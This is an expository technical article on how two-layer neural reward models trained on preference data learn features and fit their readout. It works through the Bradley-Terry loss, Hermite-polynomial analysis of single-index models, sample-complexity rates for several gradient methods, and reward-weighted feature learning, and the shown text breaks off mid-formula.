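# Learning features and fitting the output layer in neural reward models trained on preference data

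## Reward models, their features and their output layer

A reward model assigns a single number, the reward, to a candidate output such as a chatbot's answer, with higher numbers for outputs that people like better. Developers of language models fit reward models to human judgements, then use them as the objective when adjusting the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is usually a neural network with two parts. Its inner layers turn the input into a list of internal quantities, called features. Its output layer, the readout, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. These parts pose different mathematical problems, and theorists have recently studied what a developer gains by training them in turn, first the features and then the readout with the features held fixed.

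### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data are mostly comparisons, called preference pairs, in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The usual reason for this format is that people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign scores on a calibrated scale (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*).

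A comparison contains no number, so something has to connect rewards with choices. The standard connection is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write x for a whole input, meaning a prompt together with one response, and r(x) for its reward. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry model sets

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

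The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x₊) − r(x₋)),

where x₊ is the chosen input and x₋ the rejected one. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Zhao (2026), in the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the whole exercise as logistic regression on reward differences.

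The predicted probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so the data leave part of the reward undetermined. Adding to r any quantity c that depends only on the prompt changes both rewards in a pair equally, which leaves their difference and the predicted probability unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot fix the zero point of the reward for a given prompt, and a reward of 5 on one prompt against 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a way to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, mentions that earlier work usually shifts the rewards so that they average zero on each prompt.

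The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about annotators, and it can fail. Suppose that annotators prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7. Each preference requires a reward gap of 0.85, but the three gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so no rewards fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the data compare them. If the three pairs in the cycle are equally frequent, the model learns equal rewards and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every pair. They also show that the assumption holds by construction when the developer draws the better response from one generator and the worse response, independently, from another. The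 reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two generators' probabilities.

### Features and readout

Even where the Bradley-Terry model holds, a label does not show why the annotator preferred one response. Zhao gives the example of an annotator who picks a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that lacks a critical caveat. That choice does not indicate how much weight the annotator put on caution and how much on brevity, so a reward model has to infer this from many such choices. It needs features that track the properties that matter and the right coefficients on them.

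The theory studies this in the smallest network that has both parts. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, the closest existing analysis of two-stage training for reward models, use a network with one hidden layer of N units:

r(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, N.

Here x is a vector of d numbers. Unit j takes the inner product of x with its weight vector wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function s, the activation. The output s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) is the j-th feature. The vector wⱼ has length 1, so it is a direction in the input space, and the feature depends on x only through its position along that direction. The readout is the list of coefficients a₁, …, a_N.

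In a language model the same division runs between the body of the network and its last layer. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the default design. The developer takes a trained language model, feeds it the prompt and the response, reads off the vector of internal activations at the last token, and attaches a small linear layer, the scalar head, which turns that vector into one number. The coordinates of the vector play the part of the features, and the weights of the head are the readout. (A constant that the head adds to every reward cancels in every comparison.)

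The analogy is loose in several places. Each coordinate of the last internal vector is computed by dozens of layers, so no single direction wⱼ corresponds to it. All coordinates also depend on the same weights, so training cannot change one without affecting the rest, which is possible in the two-layer network. Higuchi and colleagues begin from random directions, which carry no information about the reward, whereas the body of a language model starts with features from pretraining, many of which may already be useful. Their theorems also assume that x is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers, and text does not fit that assumption.

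### Why the two parts are different problems

Freeze the features and collect them, each divided by N, in a vector φ(x). The reward is then a·φ(x), which is linear in the readout a, and the loss on one preference pair becomes

log(1 + exp(−a·(φ(x₊) − φ(x₋)))).

The function log(1 + e^(−t)) is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line segment between any two of its points. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is an average of such functions. The training loss is therefore convex in a, so any local minimum is a global one, and plain gradient descent with a sensible step size minimizes the loss. The same holds for squared error on numerical labels, where adding a penalty on the squared length of a (ridge regression) gives an explicit matrix formula for the solution. Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) use this formula for the readout of their two-layer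 network in *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*.

The loss is not convex in the directions wⱼ, because they enter through the activation. Suppose the model has one unit with no bias and an even activation, s(−t) = s(t), and some direction w minimizes the loss. Then −w gives the same rewards and the same loss. If the loss were convex, the zero vector, halfway between w and −w, would also minimize it. But at zero the feature is constant and the model predicts one half for every pair, so the loss cannot be convex if w fits the data better than that. Models with more units have more such symmetries, since exchanging two units together with their coefficients leaves the reward unchanged.

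Gradient methods often solve non-convex problems, but proving this requires following the path of training from a particular starting point. Theorists therefore like to separate the stages, first analysing how the feature directions move and then treating the fitting of the output layer as ordinary regression.

There are three training procedures to compare. In readout-only training, the developer keeps random or pretrained features fixed and fits only the readout coefficients a. Lobo and colleagues call the version with random features a random feature model. In two-stage training, the developer first trains the feature directions with the readout fixed, then freezes them and fits the readout. Higuchi and colleagues set the initial coefficients to random signs times a constant, train the directions, draw new random biases, and fit the coefficients on fresh samples. Lobo and colleagues take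 a single large gradient step on the directions before fitting the readout by ridge regression. In joint training, the usual practice for neural networks, the developer trains the features and readout together on one loss. Lambert's sample code puts the language model and the reward head in one module, so training on the Bradley-Terry loss updates both unless the developer freezes one.

### How the reward shapes the policy

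The developer does not want the reward for its own sake. The aim is a better policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses. RLHF starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually the language model before this stage of training, and looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of r under π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference, and the number β > 0, the temperature, sets the price. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

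π_r(x) = π_ref(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhao proves it with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter way is to substitute the formula for π_r into the objective, which then reads β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only at π = π_r.

A high temperature β keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and as β falls towards zero the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference policy can produce. Z is impractical to compute for a real language model because it is a sum over all possible responses, so developers approximate the optimal policy with reinforcement learning. The formula is still useful for theory because it shows how errors in the reward affect the policy. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 and β is 0.25, the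 response receives e² ≈ 7.4 times its proper weight before normalisation.

The prompt-dependent constant c also cancels here. When the policy chooses a response to a given prompt, each prompt has its own Z, and e^(c/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma beside the corresponding one for preferences. Comparisons therefore determine the reward well enough to determine this policy. Higuchi and colleagues instead tilt the distribution of the whole input x, including the prompt, with a single Z. Adding a global constant to the reward leaves their policy unchanged, but adding a different constant for each prompt does not. The two set-ups agree for a single fixed prompt, so it is safest to assume one when relating their results to preference data.

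### A test case with a known right answer

In a real reward model nobody can say which features are the correct ones. Theorists therefore study targets for which the answer is known. In a single-index model, as Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, define it, the label depends on the input only through one unknown projection. In the Gaussian version the d coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, and the true reward is

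g(θ·x),

where θ is a hidden direction of length 1 and g, the link function, is a function of one variable. The Gaussian distribution looks the same from every direction, so the inputs alone give no hint of θ. Any knowledge of it has to come from the labels.

The overlap of unit j, defined as the inner product wⱼ·θ, measures how well the unit has learned the right feature. It equals 1 when the unit points along the hidden direction θ, and for a random start it is of the order of 1/√d, about 0.03 when d is 1,000. A statistician who knew that the target had this form could search for θ directly. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) explains that the interest for neural networks is whether a general-purpose architecture and algorithm can find the structure from data without being told it exists. The model also separates learned features from fixed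 ones, since Lobo and colleagues report that kernel methods that do not adapt to the data cannot learn it to arbitrary precision from a finite sample.

Higuchi and colleagues give the learner a numerical label for each input, y = g(θ·x) + ζ, with ζ drawn uniformly from an interval around zero. In practice, preference data provide much less information, only a choice between two responses. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model chooses x₁ over x₂ with probability σ(g(θ·x₁) − g(θ·x₂)). This probability depends on two projections, one for each response, so it is not a single-index model of the whole pair, and theorems about numerical labels do not automatically apply to it.

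A concrete link function helps to keep the theory in view. The running example is

g(u) = 6u² − u⁴ − 3, with u = θ·x.

The link is −3 at u = 0, rises to its maximum of 6 at u = ±√3 ≈ ±1.73, and then falls steeply, to −30 at u = ±3. It is a polynomial with an upper bound, as the theorems of Higuchi and colleagues require. It is also minus the fourth Hermite polynomial, and Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian distribution. Its average under the reference distribution is therefore zero, and it is uncorrelated with every polynomial in x of degree three or less. A learner that looks for linear or quadratic trends in the raw labels finds none. Because the link is even, it belongs to the harder of the two classes of noiseless polynomial links in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026).

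The tilted policy for this reward changes the distribution of x only along θ. For β below 12, the density along θ has two peaks, at u = ±√(3 − β/4), which move towards ±√3 as β decreases. At β = 1 the peaks are at ±1.66, and the average true reward is about 5.35, close to the maximum of 6. A second reward model with the correct link function but a direction orthogonal to θ gives a policy that is tilted just as strongly at β = 1, but along a direction that doesn't affect the true reward. The distribution of u therefore remains standard normal, and the average true reward is zero, the same as for the reference policy.

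## First stage: recovering the hidden direction

The first stage of two-stage training has to turn the weight vectors wⱼ towards θ. Theorists measure its difficulty by the number of labelled inputs it needs, which they have worked out for noisy numerical labels y when every sample counts equally. This number depends on the dimension d, the link g and, to a surprising degree, details of the training algorithm such as the step size.

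### Hermite coefficients and the information exponent

The theory rests on the Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree. The first five are

He₀ = 1, He₁ = u, He₂ = u² − 1, He₃ = u³ − 3u, He₄ = u⁴ − 6u² + 3.

When u is a standard normal variable, the average of Heᵢ(u)Heⱼ(u) is zero for i ≠ j and i! for i = j. The i-th Hermite coefficient of a function f is the average of f(u)Heᵢ(u). Every function with finite variance is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, where the weight on Heᵢ is the i-th Hermite coefficient divided by i!.

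What makes these polynomials useful here is how they behave on two projections of the same input. Let w be a unit weight vector with overlap m = w·θ. Then θ·x and w·x are both standard normal, their correlation is m, and

average of Heᵢ(θ·x) Heⱼ(w·x) = i! mⁱ if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

The correlation between the reward and a unit's output is a sum of terms, one for each degree, and the higher-degree terms contribute much less when the overlap m is small. At m = 0.03, a degree-1 component of the link is multiplied by 0.03, and a degree-4 component by about one millionth.

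The lowest degree present in the link therefore controls the start of training. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) named it the information exponent in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. For a single-index model, it is the lowest degree k ≥ 1 at which the link has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. Degree 0 does not count because a constant added to the reward contains no information about θ. A steadily increasing link such as the logistic function has information exponent 1, the link u² has 2, and the running example, g = −He₄, has 4.

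### How the overlap grows

The standard algorithm in this theory is online spherical stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it draws a fresh sample (x, y), moves w along the gradient for that sample with step size γ, and rescales w to length 1. The readout stays frozen at small values. To see why small values help, expand the squared loss:

(y − r(x))² = y² − 2y r(x) + r(x)².

If the coefficients aⱼ are small, the last term is negligible, and training simply increases the average of y r(x). This average is a sum with one term per unit, so each unit moves independently of the others. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) use this to follow one unit at a time in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*.

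Take a single unit with coefficient a, and write cᵢ and bᵢ for the multipliers of Heᵢ in the link and in the activation s. By the rule for two projections, the average of a y s(w·x) is

C(m) = a Σᵢ i! cᵢ bᵢ mⁱ.

Its gradient with respect to w is C′(m)θ. Rescaling removes the part of this vector along w, and what is left has inner product C′(m)(1 − m²) with θ. The average change in the overlap per step is therefore

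Δm = γ (1 − m²) C′(m) ≈ γ κ m^(k−1), with κ = a · k · k! · cₖ bₖ.

The approximation holds near the start, where m is about d^(−1/2) and higher powers of m are negligible. In the running example, a unit with κ > 0 moves towards θ or −θ, whichever is closer. Either direction works because the link is even. A unit with κ < 0 drifts back towards zero overlap.

For k = 1, the drift does not depend on the overlap m, so m grows linearly. For k = 2, the drift is proportional to m, so m grows exponentially and takes about (log d)/(2γκ) steps to reach order 1. For k ≥ 3, m follows dm/dt = γκm^(k−1) and takes about d^((k−2)/2)/((k−2)γκ) steps to reach order 1.

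The step size must be small because a single sample gives a very noisy estimate of the average. The squared length of x is about d, and almost all of it lies in directions unrelated to θ. Each step therefore adds a random sideways piece to w, with squared length about γ²d, and the rescaling shrinks the overlap by about γ²dm/2. For the drift to outweigh this loss at m = d^(−1/2), γ can be at most of order d^(−k/2) when k ≥ 2. For k = 1, the limit is 1/d. With these step sizes, the step counts give about d samples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that these sample counts are both necessary and sufficient for this algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

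Most of those samples are used to make the first small gain in overlap. For k = 4, ignoring the factor 1 − m², the time needed to raise the overlap from m₀ to m is proportional to 1/m₀² − 1/m². With d = 1,000 and m₀ = d^(−1/2), the whole increase takes about 1,000 units of time. The first doubling, from 0.03 to 0.06, takes 750 units, and the stretch from 0.1 to 0.5 takes 96. Ben Arous and colleagues prove more generally that, except in the simplest problems, the initial search uses almost all the data and the descent that follows is rapid.

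### Weak and strong recovery

The literature therefore separates two milestones. A unit reaches weak recovery when its overlap is at least one over some power of log d, which in high dimension is far above d^(−1/2). It reaches strong recovery when the overlap exceeds 1 − ε for a small chosen ε. Reaching weak recovery takes most of the steps. Lee and colleagues show that about d/ε² further steps are then enough for strong recovery, up to logarithmic factors.

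The second part of the climb needs an extra condition, because once m is no longer small, every term in C(m) matters, and a higher-degree term with the wrong sign could stop the overlap before it reaches 1. Lee and colleagues assume that the coefficients of the link and the activation don't have opposite signs at any degree from the information exponent up to the degree of the link. In the running example, this condition only has to be checked at one degree.

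Strong recovery is worth having because a unit with an overlap of only 0.5 is nearly useless as a feature. If all the units point in the same direction w, with overlap m, the best prediction of the running-example reward from w·x is −m⁴He₄(w·x), which explains a share m⁸ of the reward's variance. That share is 0.4% at m = 0.5, 43% at m = 0.9 and 92% at m = 0.99.

### One giant step, or a few

Instead of many small steps, a developer can take one large step on a big batch. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyse this when the number of samples n, the dimension d and the number of units N all grow in proportion. To leading order, the first step moves unit j along

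(aⱼ/n) Σᵢ yᵢ s′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

The slope s′ fluctuates around its average, which equals the first Hermite coefficient of the activation. If we replace s′ by this average, every unit moves along the same vector, (1/n)Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, by an amount proportional to its coefficient aⱼ. The matrix of all the updates is therefore close to rank one. If the step size is above a threshold, the updated weight matrix has one singular value that is separated from the rest, which Ba and colleagues call a spike. As the number of samples grows, the common vector approaches the expectation of yx. In a single-index model, this expectation points along θ, and its length is given by the first Hermite coefficient of the link.

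Ba and colleagues then fit the readout by ridge regression on fresh samples. If the step size stays constant as the network grows, the updated features predict better than the initial random ones, but the error never falls below that of the best linear function of x. For odd activations, they prove that this limit holds after any fixed number of such steps. If the step size grows like √N, the change in the weights is comparable in size to the weights themselves, and the features can do better than any linear function. With the error function erf (a smooth S-shaped curve) as both link and activation, the prediction error falls in proportion to d/n. With tanh as both, it drops below the linear limit once n/d is large enough. The bound depends on how well the activation can approximate the link, and for a poor match it is too weak to show any gain.

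All of this requires a link with information exponent 1. In the running example, the average of y x is zero, so the common vector is pure noise. By the formula of Ba and colleagues, noise in the labels' correlation with x can still produce a spike, but that spike has no alignment with θ.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, treat the other exponents. For a single-index link with exponent k, they show that one step learns essentially nothing if n is smaller than dᵏ by any fixed power of d. With n of order dᵏ and a suitably large step, a fixed share of each weight vector lies along the hidden direction. A rough comparison of signal and noise gives the same rate. With an initial overlap of d^(−1/2), the average gradient has a component of order d^(−(k−1)/2) along θ, while averaging over n samples leaves a random error of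 length about √(d/n). The two match at n = dᵏ. The single step needs about d times as many samples as online SGD, but its advantage is speed, since many machines can compute the independent terms of the batch gradient at once.

Taking several giant steps, each on a fresh batch of order d, can help when the reward has more than one hidden direction (a multi-index model). Take the target z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are projections of x on two orthogonal directions. The first step finds the direction of z₁, because the target has a linear trend in it. With z₁ held fixed, the target is linear in z₂, so the next step finds that direction. Dandi and colleagues call this favourable pattern a staircase. For z₁ + z₂z₃, knowing z₁ reveals no linear trend in z₂ or z₃, so further steps find neither direction. A single-index link with exponent 2 or more has no linear trend for the first step to find, so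 under their scheme no fixed number of giant steps with batches of order d finds θ.

### The generative exponent

Every algorithm so far has used the labels only by multiplying y by some function of x and averaging. Theorists call such averages correlational queries. A lower bound suggests that algorithms restricted to noisy versions of these queries need about d^(k/2) samples, and a smoothed form of online SGD achieves this sample count. Lee and colleagues point out that the bound does not strictly cover gradient descent on a fixed data set, although people often cite it as if it did.

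A learner can first replace each label y with T(y), for some function T, and then look for correlations with T(y). The generative exponent of a link g is the lowest information exponent of T(g(u)) over all T with finite variance. The idea comes from *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024). Since T can be the identity, the generative exponent is never larger than the information exponent.

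In the running example squaring is enough. The square of He₄ is

He₄² = He₈ + 16He₆ + 72He₄ + 96He₂ + 24,

so the squared link has degree-2 Hermite coefficient 96 × 2! = 192. The reason is visible in the shape of g. At u = ±3 the reward is −30 and its square is 900, while the average of the square is only 24. Inputs with very large squared labels are therefore stretched out along θ, and a search for quadratic trends picks this up. No transformation can do better, because any function of an even link is even and has no degree-1 component. The generative exponent of the example is 2.

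Lee and colleagues prove that for every polynomial link, some power of the labels lowers the information exponent to 1 if the link is not even, and to 2 if it is. Non-polynomial links can be harder. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* gives the example u²e^(−u²), which has generative exponent 4. When the generative exponent k* is above 2, polynomial-time algorithms that use noisy averages of any function of x and y need at least about d^(k*/2) samples, although about d samples would be enough with unlimited computing time.

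If the label noise is symmetric and independent of x, it adds only a constant to the squared label on average, so the coefficient of 192 is unchanged. But the noise also increases the variance of the squared label. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that strong noise can create a large gap between what is learnable in principle and what is learnable in reasonable time, even for links whose generative exponent suggests they are easy to learn. Transforming the label does not help when it has only two values, such as the outcome of a comparison, because every function of such a label is linear.

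### Reused batches and larger learning rates

Squaring the labels by hand requires knowing that squaring helps. Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent can produce the powers by itself if it takes two steps on the same sample. Suppose that the first step, with learning rate η, changes w to

w′ = w + η y s′(w·x) x.

On the same sample the unit's input is now w′·x ≈ w·x + ηd · y s′(w·x), because x·x is close to d. The second step moves w along y s′(w′·x) x, and a Taylor expansion gives

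y s′(w′·x) ≈ y s′ + (ηd) y² s′s″ + ½(ηd)² y³ (s′)²s‴ + …,

with the derivatives taken at w·x. The label now appears squared and cubed, although the loss is still the ordinary squared error. On a fresh sample the first step would have moved w almost entirely in directions unrelated to the new x, and the effect would be absent.

When η is of order 1/d, the higher powers have constant size. In the running example, the y² term contributes a drift proportional to m, which is far larger than the m³ drift from the raw labels when m is small. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial link, about d samples times a power of log d bring a sizeable fraction of the units to weak recovery. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with the degree of the link. Their algorithm draws a new batch after every two steps. During the search, it also pulls the weights partway back to where they were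 before those two steps, which limits the rescaling error.

For the running example, the rates come out as follows, with constants and logarithms left out.

| Procedure | Samples | At d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One giant step on raw labels | d⁴ | 10¹² |
| Online spherical SGD on raw labels | d³ | 10⁹ |
| Smoothed online SGD on raw labels | d² | 10⁶ |
| SGD with two steps on each sample | d | 10³ |

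The last column gives orders of magnitude, which are too rough for deciding how much data to buy. A factor of (log d)² alone is nearly 50 at this dimension. Such factors are still too small to close the gap between 10⁹ and 10³.

In a simulation, Lee and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 units with the ReLU activation (zero for negative inputs, the identity for positive ones) on the link He₃, which has information exponent 3. Gradient descent for 16,384 steps on one fixed batch reached a low test error with roughly d samples. Online SGD, which used each sample once in batches of eight, did not reach even weak recovery with samples of order d².

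Reusing data is not enough by itself, though. Tsiolis and colleagues observe that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reuses the entire data set all the time, yet the best known bounds for it still depend on the information exponent. They trace the difference to the learning rate. In the expansion above, the y² term carries a factor ηd, so a small η makes it too weak to matter. For the running example their formula reduces to

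samples ≈ the smaller of d³ and d/(ηd)².

At d = 1,000, the complexity stays at 10⁹ for any η below 10⁻⁶. It falls to about 10⁶ at η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and is lowest at η = 10⁻³, the largest rate the theorem allows. Two developers who run the same algorithm on the same data could therefore face complexities that differ by a factor of a million because they chose different values of η.

Tsiolis and colleagues also describe a way to square the labels with only one step on w per sample. The algorithm temporarily updates the readout coefficient from a to a + ηy s(w·x), then uses the updated coefficient in the gradient for w, which therefore contains y² s s′. On the running example, this needs d³ samples when η is below about 1/d and about d when η is of order 1. They tested the scheme on a single unit with d = 50 and the link He₃. The number of samples needed did not change with η up to a threshold and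 then fell roughly as 1/η², as their theorem predicts. They offer the scheme as a proof of concept for what ordinary training might be doing, not as a method to adopt. For reward models, Higuchi and colleagues instead get the powers of the label by putting exponential weights on the samples.

### Several directions and structured inputs

People presumably judge a chatbot's answer by more than one property, so a reward with several hidden directions is a more realistic target. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that a two-layer network trained in two stages can also learn a broad class of such targets. For a polynomial of a fixed number of projections, the network reaches vanishing test error with about d samples and about d² computing time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d.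 Any method needs at least order d samples.

The mechanism differs from the climb of a single overlap. Near the start, each gradient step on the full data set multiplies a unit's weight vector by roughly the same matrix, built from

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓ′(y) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, taken at a prediction of zero. Repeated multiplication by a matrix stretches a vector towards the directions with the largest eigenvalues, a procedure that numerical analysts call power iteration. Here those directions span the hidden subspace, and the smaller eigenvalues come from sampling noise. If training stops too early, too much noise remains in the weights. If it runs too long, all the units line up with the single strongest direction and the network loses the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the first stage at an intermediate time, and this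 time must grow with the dimension, so no fixed number of steps achieves the optimal rate.

Zhang and colleagues' central assumption is that M, averaged over the data, has full rank on the hidden subspace. Whether this holds depends on the loss. For squared error, ℓ′(y) is proportional to y, and in the running example the averaged M then does not depend on θ, because the raw labels have no quadratic trend. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, has a clipped derivative. Suppose it clips at 6, the maximum of the reward. Clipping then changes the noiseless labels only where they fall below −6, which happens for u² above about 6.5, and this creates a correlation with u² − 1. The Huber loss, a routine choice for robustness to outliers, can thus lower the exponent from 4 to 2. The theorem does not cover targets with directions that, even with transformed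 labels, can be detected only after the network has found others. Zhang and colleagues say they do not know whether their method extends to these targets.

Assuming Gaussian inputs is a bigger idealisation than assuming a polynomial link. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), Cornacchia and Massoulié study inputs in which many coordinates are noisy copies of a few hidden yes-or-no variables, and the label is any function of those variables. They take one gradient step on the directions and then train the readout. When the total signal in the coordinates grows in proportion to d, the number of samples needed grows only as a power of log d. The powers of d in the Gaussian theory therefore arise partly because the input distribution contains no information about the hidden direction. Text is highly redundant, and the internal activations of a pretrained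 language model probably are too, which suggests that the rates above are too pessimistic for real reward models. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody has shown that such activations satisfy the clustered model.

### How failure looks, and why some units may fail

When the first stage fails, the overlaps stay near d^(−1/2) and the loss stays flat. Lee and colleagues plot only the overlap for their online SGD runs because the test error did not drop. Outside a simulation, θ is unknown, so we can monitor the loss but not the overlap. A flat loss is hard to interpret because a run shortly before success has practically the same loss curve as one that will never succeed. In the running example, about nine tenths of the climb's duration has passed by the time units reach an overlap of 0.1, but they explain only 10⁻⁸ of the variance.

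Only some of the units need to succeed. Some fail because they begin with an unusually small overlap, and others because their readout coefficient or activation has the wrong sign, which makes κ negative and moves them away from θ. Lee and colleagues give each unit an activation with random signs in its Hermite coefficients and show that a fraction of the units meets all the sign conditions. This fraction is exponentially small in the degree of the link but doesn't depend on d. Higuchi and colleagues likewise prove recovery for a constant fraction. If each unit has a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all the units in a network of 200 fail is about 1 in 30,000.

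A modest number of units aligned with θ is enough because the hidden function has only one variable. These units differ only in their biases, so the readout has to build the curve g from shifted copies of the activation. In the analysis of Lee and colleagues, the number of units needed for a given accuracy grows at most as a power of log d. The units that failed to align remain in the network as random features, and the readout has to learn to give them little weight.

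## Choosing the training signal for the first stage

At the start of training, while the network's output is close to zero, gradient descent moves each unit along the average of

t · s′(w·x) x,

where the multiplier t is a number that depends on the label. For squared error on raw scores, t is the label y itself. What decides how fast the overlap grows is the lowest degree at which t, viewed as a function of u = θ·x, has a nonzero Hermite coefficient. A developer who wants to compare training signals can therefore work out this coefficient for each of them before training anything. The candidates for a reward model are raw scores, scores weighted by the exponential of the reward, and comparisons between two responses. In the running example, g = −He₄, raw scores contain nothing below degree 4, and the generative exponent of 2 is the lowest that any signal can reach.

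### Weighting samples by their reward

Higuchi and colleagues train the feature directions on the weighted squared error

average of e^(y/β₁) (y − r(x))²,

where β₁ is the feature-learning temperature. The weights imitate the tilted policy, so a weighted average over reference samples measures the error on the inputs that this policy would favour. The true reward is unknown, and the noisy label y takes its place.

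The gradient of this loss contains the factor e^(y/β₁)(y − r(x)). With small readout coefficients the part containing r(x) is negligible, which leaves the multiplier

t = y e^(y/β₁) = y + y²/β₁ + y³/(2β₁²) + …

Every power of the label now appears, although the developer has chosen only a weight. Some power gᴵ of a polynomial link attains the generative exponent, here called p. Take I to be the smallest such power. Lemma 4.2 of Higuchi and colleagues states that the degree-p coefficient of the weighted signal is

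U(β₁) = H / ((I − 1)! β₁^(I−1)) + a remainder of order β₁^(−I),

where H is the degree-p Hermite coefficient of gᴵ.

This follows from the Taylor series. The term with yᴵ supplies the leading part, because I is the smallest power of g that has a degree-p component. Label noise only mixes in lower powers of g, which contribute nothing. The remainder stays finite because the reward has an upper bound and the noise is bounded, so the weight e^(y/β₁) is bounded above. The lemma also shows that all coefficients below degree p are zero at every temperature, since p is the generative exponent and no function of the label has a nonzero coefficient below that degree.

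It follows that above some threshold temperature, which does not depend on d, the signal is at least a constant times β₁^(−(I−1)). Theorem 4.3 turns this into recovery times for online spherical SGD with frozen readout coefficients and no biases. With high probability a constant fraction of the units recovers θ, and up to logarithmic factors the times are

- weak recovery: β₁^(2(I−1)) · d^(p−1), with d in place of d^(p−1) when p = 1;
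- strong recovery, to an overlap of 1 − ε: β₁^(2(I−1)) · d / ε².

Each step uses one fresh sample, so these times are also sample counts. A weaker signal slows the drift and lowers the largest usable step size, so the time is proportional to 1/U², which gives the exponent 2(I − 1). For polynomial links, p is 1 or 2, and the theorem's guarantee holds with about d samples at any fixed temperature above the threshold. In the running example, p and I are both 2, so both times grow as β₁²d.

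The theorem's only condition on the activation is a nonzero coefficient at degree p. This is enough for units to leave the starting region, but the drift formula in the previous section suggests that strong recovery needs more. In the running example, the degree-4 coefficient of the weighted signal is minus the average of y²e^(y/β₁), so it is negative at every temperature, while the degree-2 coefficient is positive at the temperatures worked out below. If the activation has equal multipliers at the two degrees, then at β₁ = 720 the two drifts cancel at an overlap of about 0.07, and the unit stops there. Multipliers of opposite sign avoid this, and Lee and colleagues impose this kind of sign condition.

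The analysis also keeps only the leading correlation term of the gradient, omitting the part that involves the network's own output. It assumes that each step uses a new Gaussian input with a numerical score y. A developer who has only preference pairs has no y to put in the exponent.

### How low and how high the temperature can go

A high temperature β₁ makes the weights nearly equal, so the training signal approaches the raw scores. When I = 2, the useful y² term shrinks like 1/β₁, so doubling the temperature quadruples the number of samples needed. In the limit of infinite temperature, the degree-2 signal in the running example disappears, and the first stage again needs about d³ samples.

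Higuchi and colleagues justify the lower limit on the temperature intuitively. Before the features are reliable, a low temperature concentrates training on a few high-reward samples that may be misleading. This is plausible at d = 1,000, where an input with the maximum reward of 6 has θ·x = ±1.73 but a length of about 32, so its direction has an overlap of only 0.055 with θ. A unit trained on only a handful of such inputs moves almost at random, and it takes an average over many of them to point toward θ.

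Label noise makes the concentration worse, because the weight e^(y/β₁) favours samples with lucky noise. If the noise is uniform between −τ and τ, the noise part of the weights reduces the effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) to a fraction

(β₁/τ) tanh(τ/β₁)

of the actual number. For τ = 6 the fraction is 90% at β₁ = 10 and 17% at β₁ = 1.

In the proof, the threshold has a more technical job, which is to keep the leading term of the expansion larger than the remainder. How high it must be depends on the link. For the running example a direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives

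U(β₁) = 192/β₁ − 13,824/β₁² + 1,202,688/β₁³ − …

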